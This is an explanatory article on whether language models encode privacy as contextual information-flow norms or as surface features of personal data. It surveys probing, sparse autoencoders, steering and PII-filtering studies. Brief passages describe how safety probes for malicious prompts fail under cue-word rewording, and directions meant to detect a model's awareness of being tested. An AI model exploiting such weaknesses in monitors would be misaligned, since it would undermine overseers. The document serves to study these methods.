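# Whether language models represent privacy as contextual information norms or as surface features of personal data

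## What is the difference between privacy as a norm and privacy as a kind of data?

People use large language models to draft email, summarise medical notes and search company files, which involves a great deal of information about people outside the conversation. There are two competing ideas of privacy that could guide how models should handle this information. In the first, privacy is a property of certain kinds of data, such as names, addresses and diagnoses. In the second, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (CI), people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of its social context. Models already behave as if they had some notion of privacy, since they decline some requests for personal details and comply with others. Researchers have begun to ask which of the two ideas that notion resembles, both in the models' behaviour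 and in their internal computations.

A doctor treating a patient for depression tells a consulting specialist about the depression to get advice on the medication. A few days later, she tells some friends about it at a dinner party. She shares the same fact about the same patient both times, but only the dinner-party conversation violates the patient's privacy. The difference comes from who the listeners are and the terms on which they hear the fact, not from the word "depression" or the medical record behind it.

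### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) addresses public surveillance, such as video cameras, shopper cards and online records, which existing theories of privacy handled badly. *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov's lecture on the article, describes three earlier legal principles, which limit government agents, restrict access to sensitive information and protect private spaces. Each principle separates protected cases from unprotected ones, and a shop that logs what its customers buy is unprotected under all three, because the shop is not the government, groceries are not sensitive and the aisle is not a private space.

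Nissenbaum's 2004 alternative rested on two kinds of norm, which Zimmer (2005) explains with everyday cases in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness determine what information belongs in a setting. People discuss their physical condition with a physician but not their investments, and the reverse is true with a financial adviser. Norms of distribution determine where the information may go next. Friends tell each other almost anything, but a friend may not repeat it to a third person. Breaching either kind of norm violates contextual integrity.

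Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, calls these settings contexts. She describes them as social domains, such as health care or education, each with its own roles, activities and purposes, and warns against thinking of them as places. For example, a doctor who asks a specialist about a dosage at a dinner party is still practising medicine, while two nurses gossiping in a hospital corridor are not.

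In her 2009 book *Privacy in Context*, and in the articles that followed, Nissenbaum recast the norms in a single form with five parameters. The doctor's two conversations look like this:

| Parameter | Consultation | Dinner party |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the treating doctor | the treating doctor |
| Recipient | a consulting specialist | friends |
| Data subject | the patient | the patient |
| Information type | diagnosis of depression | diagnosis of depression |
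| Transmission principle | in confidence, for treatment | none beyond ordinary conversation |

The transmission principle, the condition under which information passes from one party to another, is the least familiar of the five parameters. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, compares it to a sluicegate and uses the example of a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the credit report passes to the bank on the condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Transmission principles include consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion, purchase and reciprocity. Many writers have defined privacy as control over information about oneself, and in Nissenbaum's view they mistook one transmission principle for the whole of privacy.

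She makes the same complaint about definitions that rest on "sensitive" information. The parameters are independent, so no single one can fully define what people expect. Changing any one creates a new flow (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2024, *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*), which may breach a norm that the old flow complied with.

This scheme does not sort data into fixed public and private categories. Nissenbaum judges the move of court records online by comparing the five parameters before and after it, whereas officials could argue that the records were already public because anyone could read them at the courthouse. A camera in a public square also changes a transmission principle, because passers-by can no longer see who is looking at them. Much information that people regard as private flows appropriately, as when taxpayers report their earnings to the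 tax office or tenants show landlords their finances. Nissenbaum denies that anyone gives up privacy in these cases, because she does not equate privacy with stopping the flow of information. On this account, withholding the diagnosis from the specialist would give the patient no more privacy and might lead to worse treatment.

Some flows have no norm to govern them. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, distinguish conformance, where the flow fits the norms, from breach, where it departs from one, and from lacuna, where no relevant norm exists. A breach or a lacuna calls for further evaluation. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, but she lets a new practice displace them if it does better by the people affected, by general ethical and political values and by the purposes of the context. Passing a patient's infection on to public health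 officials against the patient's wishes can pass that test. (Whose norms to apply when people disagree is a dispute of its own.)

### Norms in notation

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated parts of the theory into logic. In a simplified notation, a flow is a tuple of five values:

x = (s, r, q, t, p)

Here s is the sender, r the recipient, q the data subject, t the information type and p the transmission principle. A norm permits or forbids a flow based on some or all of these values. The original version by Barth and colleagues is richer because it uses temporal logic, which can express the order of events, so a rule can require consent before a flow or notice after it.

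Real policies contain many norms, so the logic needs a rule for combining them. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give one that they drew from two US laws: the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers health information, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial information. A positive norm allows a flow if some condition holds. A negative norm allows a flow only if some condition holds. An acceptable flow satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it:

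OK(x) = (N₁⁺ or N₂⁺ or …) and (N₁⁻ and N₂⁻ and …)

HIPAA has a positive norm that lets health-care providers disclose health information for treatment, and the doctor's consultation satisfies it. The dinner-party conversation satisfies no positive norm, so it fails the first bracket. Suppose the doctor also sends the specialist her notes from psychotherapy sessions. A negative norm in HIPAA requires the patient's authorisation for this, unless the person who wrote the notes is using them for treatment. The specialist did not write them, so without authorisation the disclosure fails the second bracket, even though it still satisfies the positive norm for treatment.

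*GOLDCOIN* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scheme of permitting and forbidding norms to turn HIPAA into training material for language models. It used 269 norms that permit a flow of information and 40 that forbid one. A count of clauses is a crude measure, but it is evidence against the idea that health privacy mostly means not sharing health information.

Datta and colleagues also work through a simplified rule of their own, under which a hospital may send health information to the patient's doctor for treatment, or to anyone if the patient has consented. Written out, the rule accepts a flow when

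(t is not health information) or (r is a doctor of q, and the purpose is treatment) or (q consented earlier).

The first condition depends only on the type of information. Anything that applies this rule, whether a person, an audit program or a language model, has to recognise health information before it can apply the rest of the rule. Recognising types of data is therefore part of following a norm, and evidence that a system does this doesn't show that it does only this.

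The other conditions are harder to check. Datta and colleagues observe that a program can often look up the attributes of the data, the roles of the parties and the order of events, but purposes and beliefs usually need a human judge. Their logic therefore treats each statement as true, false or unknown. A statement is unknown when a fact is missing, which differs from a lacuna, where the facts are clear but no norm covers them. Datta has also urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter to the existing five, for how the recipient uses the information, because US privacy rules mention use so often. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded.

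### Privacy as personal data

Most privacy software treats privacy as a kind of data rather than as a norm. Personal data is information that identifies or describes a person, such as a name, address or account number. Engineers often call it personally identifiable information (PII). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Many laws give extra protection to a sensitive class of personal data. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) lists the usual categories, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, and biometric and genetic data.

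If privacy is a kind of data, protecting it means finding items of personal data and masking them. Software can find items with a fixed format by matching patterns. A payment card number, for example, has a known range of lengths and a final digit that serves as a checksum. Names and street addresses follow no single pattern, so engineers train a classifier on text where people have labeled them by hand. The software then deletes each item it finds or replaces it with a placeholder.

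Treating privacy as a kind of data has merits. Some data are risky nearly everywhere. It is hard to think of many settings in which a stranger should receive someone's banking password, so a rule that blocks passwords regardless of the recipient will seldom do harm. Detection is also simple, since the program needs only the text and not the relationship between the people in it. And an auditor can count how many of the items marked as private the program caught and how many harmless words it flagged by mistake, but has no comparable count for purposes and beliefs.

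Masking names can even serve a norm about how information flows. Zimmer notes that a physician may share a patient's symptoms with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Without the name, the recipient cannot tell whose symptoms they are, so the flow no longer identifies the data subject.

Nissenbaum accepts that this kind of shortcut may make sense within a carefully defined setting. A hospital, for example, could sort its records into two classes with different restrictions, giving fewer people access to records of mental disorders than to most other records. The shortcut works because the rest of the information flow stays roughly constant. The senders and recipients are hospital staff, the subjects are patients, and the purpose is care. She asks for vigilance about those assumptions, and the dinner party shows why, since the record keeps the same label there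 even though the recipient has changed.

Masking can also miss identifying details. Friends at a dinner table may recognise the patient from an age and a job, even if nobody says a name. Nissenbaum retells a harder case from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. A guest later says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. A bystander who hears both remarks now knows that the guest is a murderer, though neither remark alone links a named person to a crime. The case is also difficult for contextual integrity, because norms for the two remarks may not cover what a listener can infer from them. Nissenbaum regards this kind of inference, when machines carry it out on large collections of data, as a serious challenge to her theory.

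The types of data that software finds most easily are often poor guides to whether a flow of information is appropriate. Nissenbaum points out that names and addresses, unlike diagnoses or school grades, belong to no particular context. They appear in love letters, court summonses and parcel labels, so finding a name does little to identify which norms apply. Solove objects more broadly that "nothing meaningful for regulation can be determined solely by looking at the data itself." But he wants the law to focus on harm and risk, which shows that one can reject the data-type picture without accepting Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

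### The two pictures as functions

Suppose a model computes some internal score V for how badly a flow violates privacy. The two pictures then correspond to two functions:

V(x) = f(t)

V(x) = g(s, r, q, t, p)

Under the surface hypothesis, the model's privacy signal has the first form and depends on the kind of data or on sensitive wording, regardless of the flow. Under the norm hypothesis, the signal has the second form and depends on how the parts of the flow combine under a norm. The function f gives the doctor's two conversations the same score because t is the same in both, so it must be wrong about one of them, whereas g can give them different scores.

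Mathematically, f is a special case of g in which four of the five arguments make no difference. There is also middle ground between them. A model might give every information type a score and every recipient a score, and add the two. Such a signal would respond to the recipient, so it would not fit the surface hypothesis in its pure form, but it would not amount to a norm either. Zimmer's example of the physician and the financial adviser shows why:

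| | To a physician | To a financial adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Physical condition | appropriate | inappropriate |
| Salary | inappropriate | appropriate |

Let a(t) be the score for the type, b(r) the score for the recipient, and c the threshold above which the model treats a flow as a violation. To get the two inappropriate cells right, the model needs

a(condition) + b(adviser) > c and a(salary) + b(physician) > c,

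so the four scores together must exceed 2c. To get the two appropriate cells right, it needs

a(condition) + b(physician) ≤ c and a(salary) + b(adviser) ≤ c,

so the same four scores together must not exceed 2c. No choice of scores meets both demands. A model that fills in this table correctly has to treat type and recipient jointly, which is what "combine" means in the norm hypothesis. Telling the possibilities apart in a real model takes test cases that vary one part of a flow at a time.

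### Reading and changing a model's internal states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a vector for every token, typically thousands of numbers long, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer lets a token's hidden state take in information from the tokens before it. The hidden state at the last word of a sentence about the dinner party can therefore carry information about the doctor, the patient and the friends.

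A linear probe tests whether someone can read a given property from hidden states. The researcher collects texts with a known label, say y = 1 for a violation and y = 0 for an acceptable flow, runs them through the model, and records the hidden state h at one layer. The researcher then fits a simple classifier, usually logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To fit the probe, the researcher chooses w and b so that the predicted probabilities match the labels as well as possible, without changing the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on texts that were not used to fit it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

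A high AUROC means that the hidden states contain something correlated with the label, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind. If every violation in the texts mentions a diagnosis and no acceptable flow does, the probe may simply detect diagnoses. If a hidden state were just the sum of one vector for the information type and another for the recipient, w · h would also be a sum, and no linear probe could classify all four cells of the physician and adviser table correctly. If a probe does classify them correctly, the model has already combined information type and recipient in the hidden state.

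The weights w also define a direction, a vector in the space of hidden states along which a property varies. A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the acceptable flows from the average hidden state of the violations.

Probes require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

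h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The dₖ are the dictionary directions, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in h. The aₖ are activations that measure how strongly each direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many activations at once, so most of the aₖ are zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction with its activation a feature, and they name features by reading the passages where the activation is highest. For example, they might name a feature that is active on telephone numbers "contact details". The name is a guess about what the feature tracks, and other passages can show that it is wrong.

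None of this reveals whether the model makes any use of what the researcher has found. For that, researchers turn to steering. They take a direction v and add a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

They then compare the model's output with and without the change. A related method, ablation, removes the part of h that lies along v. If the output shifts in the expected way, the direction has some influence on behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish. A small α may have no effect, and a large one can push the hidden states so far from their normal range that the model's answers get worse on every subject, not just privacy.

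## What would show which of the two a model represents?

Suppose a company's assistant, built on a language model, gets a request to send an employee's diagnosis to the payroll office, and it declines. That fits the norm hypothesis, but it fits the surface hypothesis just as well, since a model that withholds every diagnosis would decline too. When people say that a model "represents privacy", they may mean any of four things:

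- The model detects personal data. Its hidden states differ depending on whether a text contains, say, a diagnosis.
- The model encodes the parts of the flow, such as the fact that payroll is the recipient and that the employee has not consented.
- The model combines those parts into a verdict that the flow is appropriate or inappropriate.
- The model uses that verdict when it acts, so the verdict affects what it discloses.

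The two hypotheses differ on whether a model combines the parts of an information flow, such as the sender, the recipient and the type of data, to represent whether the flow fits the norms of its context. Both allow for a model that detects personal data, so detection doesn't show which is right. Encoding the parts of a flow is also weak evidence, because any model that can answer "Who received the email?" has to keep track of the recipient, and it could do so without any notion of privacy.

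A model might also represent a privacy norm in some sense without using it. It might correctly judge whether a disclosure is appropriate when asked, yet still leak private information when drafting an email because that judgment doesn't affect what it writes.

### A two-by-two test

Take two types of information and two recipients, and keep the sender, the data subject and everything else the same:

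| | To the treating doctor | To payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | appropriate | violation |
| Bank account number | violation | appropriate |

A detector of data type gets half of these cases right. If it flags only diagnoses, it correctly flags the one sent to payroll, but it also flags the one sent to the doctor and misses the account number sent to the doctor. If it flags both types, it catches both violations but blocks both acceptable flows. Flagging neither type also gets half the cases right, as does looking only at the recipient. A more accurate detector would not help, because this one already identifies the data type perfectly in this example.

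Adding a score for the type to a score for the recipient does not solve the problem either, for the same reason as with the physician and the financial adviser. The two violations together contain the same four scores as the two acceptable flows, so the two pairs have equal totals, and the violations can't both exceed the threshold while the acceptable flows both stay within it.

An additive score can still reach 75% accuracy on these four flows. Suppose it is high for diagnoses and high for payroll, and only the two together exceed the threshold. It then correctly classifies the diagnosis sent to payroll and both acceptable flows, and misses only the account number sent to the doctor. Its AUROC is 0.5, because one violation ranks above both acceptable flows and the other ranks below both. An accuracy of 75% on a table like this is therefore no evidence that the model represents a norm.

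The additive score has no interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one thing never depends on the value of another. Changing the recipient from the doctor to payroll should raise the privacy signal for a diagnosis and lower it for an account number. An additive score moves in the same direction for both, even if it is converted into a probability or its scale is stretched. Norms of this kind depend on the pairing of recipient and information, since a doctor's role entitles her to some facts and not to others, so the a test should look for interaction between parameters.

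It isn't conclusive, though, because a model could fill in the table from word association alone. "Diagnosis" and "doctor" often occur together in ordinary text, as do "account number" and "payroll". A third parameter helps to distinguish word association from a representation of norms. The verdicts should reverse if the doctor wants the diagnosis for a drug company's mailing list, or if the employee has asked payroll to pass it to an insurer, even though "diagnosis" is associated with "doctor" and "payroll" just as strongly or weakly as before.

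The verdict should also stay the same when one consulting specialist is replaced with another, or one patient's name with another. A signal that changes whenever the recipient does is tracking recipients rather than information norms.

The result also depends on the kind of probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, placed two independent yes-or-no features in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to tell whether the two had the same value, which is the pattern in the table above. A linear probe scored 0.501, about chance. A quadratic probe, which can multiply features together, scored 1.000. The space held the two features separately, so the quadratic probe computed the combination itself.

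They found a milder version in real language models when testing whether a subject and its verb agree in number. A linear combination of separate scores for the two words reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, while a combination that multiplied the scores reached 0.90 to 0.96. Similarly, a flexible probe could read "diagnosis" and "payroll" from a hidden state and work out the violation itself. Success with such a probe supports the claim that the model encodes the information, but showing that the model combines it requires a linear probe.

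### Cue words

Even a linear probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In the doctor's two conversations, which resemble a pair in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026), the violation takes place at a "dinner party" and the acceptable flow does not. If many of the examples follow this pattern, a probe can score well by detecting mentions of a party instead of violations of a norm.

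In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but their accuracy often fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on a different collection of malicious requests. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, usually scoring above 95%.

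The researchers then had a model rewrite the malicious requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these as malicious, and accuracy fell by 60 to 90 points. When the researchers changed the structure of the harmless requests as well, most of the accuracy recovered. The probes also misclassified as malicious 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

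A privacy experiment can use both checks. The first is to train a word-counting classifier on the same texts. If it scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is little evidence that the model represents more than surface features. The second is to test the probe on cases where the cue words suggest the wrong answer, such as Nissenbaum's examples of a consultation at a dinner party and gossip in a hospital corridor. A probe that relies on the words "dinner party" and "hospital" will get both wrong.

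### Prompts that ask for the answer

A model computes its next word from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. If the prompt describes a flow and ends "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is", as in Wang, Xiong and Shu's template, the next word will probably be something like "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so that hidden state has to contain the model's answer. A probe that finds the answer there shows that the model can judge the flow when asked, which a researcher could also learn by reading the model's reply. This result is much weaker evidence that the model forms the same judgement while it summarises a file or writes an email.

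Asking for a classification also changes the hidden state in less obvious ways. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added different endings to prompts before probing for malicious requests, and tested each probe on datasets it was not trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, telling the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign" raised the probe's AUROC by 3.8 points. Telling it to label the input "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, raised it by 3.6. An irrelevant fact about the ocean and an instruction to read carefully made almost no difference. Results were similar on a Gemma model, except that the ocean fact also helped a little. Effects were small on a Qwen model, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. Part of what a probe detects therefore comes from the format of the question.

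The wording of a prompt can also change the direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to capture whether a model detects that it is being tested. He built each direction by subtracting average hidden states, as in the simple method described earlier, and wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of framings. Two directions from the same framing but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different framings had a similarity of 0.37. The resulting score rose with model size under some framings and fell under others.

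Noël's results concern awareness of testing, and privacy directions may be more stable. But the method is the same, so results from one template are weak evidence that a model has a single privacy direction. A better experiment would use many wordings and also read hidden states at a neutral point, such as the end of the description, before any question about privacy.

### Combinations that are readable anyway

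In the two-by-two table, a flow is a violation when exactly one of two statements is true, "the information is medical" or "the recipient is medical". Logicians call this relation exclusive or, or XOR. A linear probe can read an XOR even when the model had no reason to compute it, which makes a successful probe harder to interpret.

Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) is evidence against this. Marks took true and false statements about cities, some of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on hidden states from LLaMA-2-13B to identify statements that began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, although a model has no obvious use for this combination. Other arbitrary pairs gave similar results. When Marks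 shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the name and the "not", but their accuracy on the combination was no better than the 75% a linear probe can reach when the two features are represented only separately. The higher accuracy therefore depended on something the model had learned.

It is unclear how general this is. One commenter on the post tried a similar test on another model, pairing the names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and reached only 75%. Another suggested that models don't compute these XORs separately. If the presence of one feature slightly disturbs how the model computes the other, a probe could pick up the XOR from that disturbance alone.

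*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) helps explain such accidents. It describes a small network that learned to compute whether pairs of inputs were both active, spreading every calculation across all its neurons. A linear readout of the same neurons could also recover other combinations of inputs, including XOR, that the network was not trained to produce. Reading the XOR took much larger weights than reading a single input (the largest was 13.3, compared with 4). The usual methods for fitting probes penalise large weights, so they tend to favour the simple feature when both fit the data.

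A linear probe that fills in all four cells is therefore weaker evidence of a privacy verdict than it seems. The model may have combined the information type with the recipient as a by-product of other processing, without using the result as a verdict. The strength of the signal may help distinguish the two cases. In Marks's data, the XOR accounted for much less of the variation in hidden states than the name or the "not" did. A verdict that the model computes for a purpose would probably account for more of the variation than the XOR did, although nobody has established how much more.

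### Control tasks and held-out combinations

A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and a typical experiment has a few hundred or a few thousand texts, so even a linear probe may be able to fit arbitrary labels. Testing on new texts offers limited protection against this if the texts reuse the same templates with different names.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a deliberately meaningless task. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined

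selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have memorised most of its answers.

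Their design needs changes before it can be used to study privacy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that a word in the control task always has the same label, whereas "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. A natural adaptation is to pair, say, ten information types with ten recipients and give each of the 100 pairs a random verdict that stays the same in every sentence about that pair. If a probe learns the random verdicts as easily as the real ones, its success on the real ones is not evidence that the model represents a norm.

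*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, which is too strong a conclusion for privacy. Random verdicts also break the link between "dinner party" and violations, so a probe that relies on those words would do well on the real task and badly on the control, making it highly selective. Control tasks guard against memorisation, but cue words need the separate checks described above.

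A stricter test is to train the probe on some pairs of information type and recipient and test it on others, with every type and every recipient appearing in training under both verdicts. A probe trained on random verdicts cannot predict the held-out pairs and stays at 50% accuracy, but one trained on real norms can succeed if the hidden states place those pairs on the correct side of its boundary.

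This test needs a grid larger than two by two. If a probe is trained on only three cells of the earlier table, an additive score fits them perfectly but gets the fourth wrong. The score ranks account numbers as safer than diagnoses and doctors as safer than payroll, so it rates an account number sent to a doctor as the safest flow of all.

### Readable and used

A model could pass all these tests without using the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes from a successful probe only that the hidden states carry information correlated with the property. If every reasonable probe fails, that is fairly strong evidence that the information is absent, though a better probe could still find it.

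Belinkov's review describes mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes can read from them. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for the grammatical number of a subject and its verb to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model got better at examples that depended on agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that probes could read very accurately did not always change the model's predictions much. Belinkov also reports that probes can detect a property even when the model did not need it for its training task.

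Testing whether a model uses a representation of privacy requires changing its hidden states and observing what it discloses. Finding a direction that makes the model disclose less isn't enough, because a direction for general caution or refusal would do that too. It would also stop the model from sharing a patient's diagnosis with their doctor.

A sharper experiment would replace the part of the hidden state that encodes "doctor" with the part that encodes "payroll", without changing the text. If the model applies a norm to the recipient it has encoded, it should become less likely to send the diagnosis and more likely to send the account number. A change in general caution would make it more likely to send both or less likely to send both.

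The table below shows what each hypothesis predicts in its pure form. The grids contain equal numbers of violations and acceptable flows for each type and each recipient.

| Test | Surface hypothesis | Norm hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for personal data | succeeds | succeeds |
| Probes for recipient and transmission principle | may succeed, for reasons unrelated to privacy | succeed |
| Privacy signal on the two-by-two table | 50% correct | all four cells correct |
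| Recipient changes from doctor to payroll | signal stays the same | signal rises for the diagnosis and falls for the account number |
| Only the transmission principle changes | signal stays the same | signal changes wherever the norm depends on it |
| Cue words change but the flow does not | signal may change | signal stays the same |
| Held-out pairs of type and recipient | 50% correct | well above 50%, while random verdicts stay at 50% |
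| Researcher swaps the encoded recipient | disclosure stays the same | model discloses the diagnosis less and the account number more |

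## Do models have internal detectors for personal data?

Both hypotheses predict that probes for personal data will succeed, and these probes do, often easily. Researchers have read names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the hidden states of several models, and one company filters its users' messages this way. How much we can learn about privacy from these results depends on the researchers' labels and on what else could have produced the scores.

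### Names and addresses in Llama 3.1 8B

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes a filter for messages that people send to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from English and Japanese messages before processing them further. Failing to catch personal data was worse than raising a false alarm, and the filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message. The performance figures come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

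The filter uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside the main one and only reads the messages. The program splits each message into sections of up to 128 tokens and runs them through Llama. For each token, it takes the hidden state after layer 12 of 32. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features turns that hidden state into a short list of active features. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, then labels the token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

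The random forest needs labelled examples, but real messages were too sensitive to use, so Goodfire had a language model write the training messages without access to Rakuten's data. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data. They were therefore a good test, because probes often learn the quirks of their training set. On real messages, probes on the raw hidden states lost much of their recall (the share of personal data they catch), while the probe on sparse autoencoder features lost considerably less. This surprised Goodfire, because most earlier comparisons had found no such advantage for sparse autoencoders.

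Goodfire also asked Llama in words to find the personal data. It compared the two methods by F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The prompted model scored 51%, and the probe on the same model scored 96%. Goodfire concludes that hidden states can contain a lot of information that prompting fails to bring out.

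Part of the gap probably arises because the probe learned from labelled examples what counts as an item and where one starts and stops, while the prompted model had only its instructions. Most of the probes also seem to have run on the base version of Llama, which isn't trained to follow instructions. If the prompted comparison used that version too, it would have done badly regardless of how much the model had encoded. Still, 96% is strong evidence that these types of data can be read from a middle layer.

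The probe's success is weaker evidence that Llama has a "phone number" detector. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller model, for the same task. DeBERTa matched the probe when a prediction had to cover an item exactly and beat it when covering half the item was enough, so the task doesn't require anything specific to Llama. The best probe was also a random forest, which is nonlinear and can combine simpler features, like the quadratic probe in Lee and Kondor's experiment. It may have identified phone numbers by combining a run of digits with a nearby word like "call".

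The features that Goodfire's probe uses could help settle this. Goodfire describes them as very interpretable but has not reported them. A feature that is active on every phone number would suggest a detector for a type of data, while one that is active on a patient's number but not on a restaurant's would suggest something closer to a norm.

### Email addresses in Gemma2-2b

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, and then changed the hidden states to see the effect. They used 41,952 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Half of the passages contained an email address, according to a regular expression (a text search pattern). For each passage, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer, then fitted a logistic regression to the averages to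 predict whether a passage contained an address.

The probe's accuracy was 92.9% after the first of the model's 26 layers, peaked at 94.7% after the tenth, and fell to 91.5% after the last. Nearly all of the signal was therefore present before the model had done much processing. This is unsurprising, since the @ sign makes an email address easy to recognize. The regular expression that made the labels scores 100% on them without a language model. The probe may not even have needed the address, because passages with email addresses probably come disproportionately from mailing lists and contact pages, and an average over a whole passage could reveal what kind of text it is.

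Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on staff emails from the energy company Enron that became public during a federal investigation. They gave the model 13,200 prompts, combining 3,300 names with four templates such as "The email address of [NAME] is". It completed about 680 of them (5.15%) with the right address. Leakage here means reproducing a memorised address for anyone who asks, which is different from disclosing something that a stated norm protects.

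To reduce it, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the tenth layer. In one method, they zeroed the features that activated most strongly on Enron passages containing email addresses. In another, they steered the model away from a direction that separates text with email addresses from text without them. They found that direction either by fitting a probe to the features or by taking the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text.

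| Change to Gemma2-2b | Email leakage | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% |
| 100 features set to zero | 3.72% | 58.54% |
| 1,000 features set to zero | 0.03% | 58.25% |
| Steering with a probe direction, α = −100 | 2.35% | 58.16% |
| Steering with a probe direction, α = −300 | 0.00% | 57.96% |
| Steering with a difference of averages, α = −300 | 0.00% | 53.83% |

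The probe direction came from ordinary text with and without email addresses, yet subtracting it stopped Gemma from producing addresses it had memorised from Enron. Gemma apparently uses something close to that direction when it writes an address, which a probe alone could not have shown. In the last row, accuracy on unrelated questions also fell by almost five points, a familiar risk of steering too hard.

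But a model that had lost the ability to write any email address would produce the same figures. The three benchmarks cover general knowledge, school science and physical common sense, which probably don't require writing email addresses. A further test could ask the steered model to copy a company's public support address from its prompt. If it could not, the intervention would be blocking a type of data regardless of the information flow. Even that would not confirm the surface hypothesis, because the researchers chose a direction for email addresses, and the model may represent privacy somewhere else.

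### One phone number in a long document

Averaging hidden states worked for Frikha and colleagues, but it can also hide personal data. Suppose a document has n tokens, m of them belong to a phone number, and each of those m hidden states differs from a typical one by a vector v. The average then shifts by only

(m / n) v

A ten-token number in a document of 2,048 tokens makes up about half a percent of v. A probe that scores each token separately and keeps the highest score avoids this dilution.

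Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, compared the two approaches on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. They imagined a developer who wants to train on users' queries but leave out any that contain personal data. They took long documents that they treated as free of personal data, inserted a second document full of it into about half of them, and cut everything to 2,048 tokens. A small neural network that read the average hidden state was 72% accurate, with 8.4 million trainable parameters. A probe that scored each position and kept the highest score reached 100% with 412,000 parameters. A third probe also reached 100%, with 8,200 parameters. It reused Qwen's small module for drafting several tokens ahead, which can draw on every position in the text.

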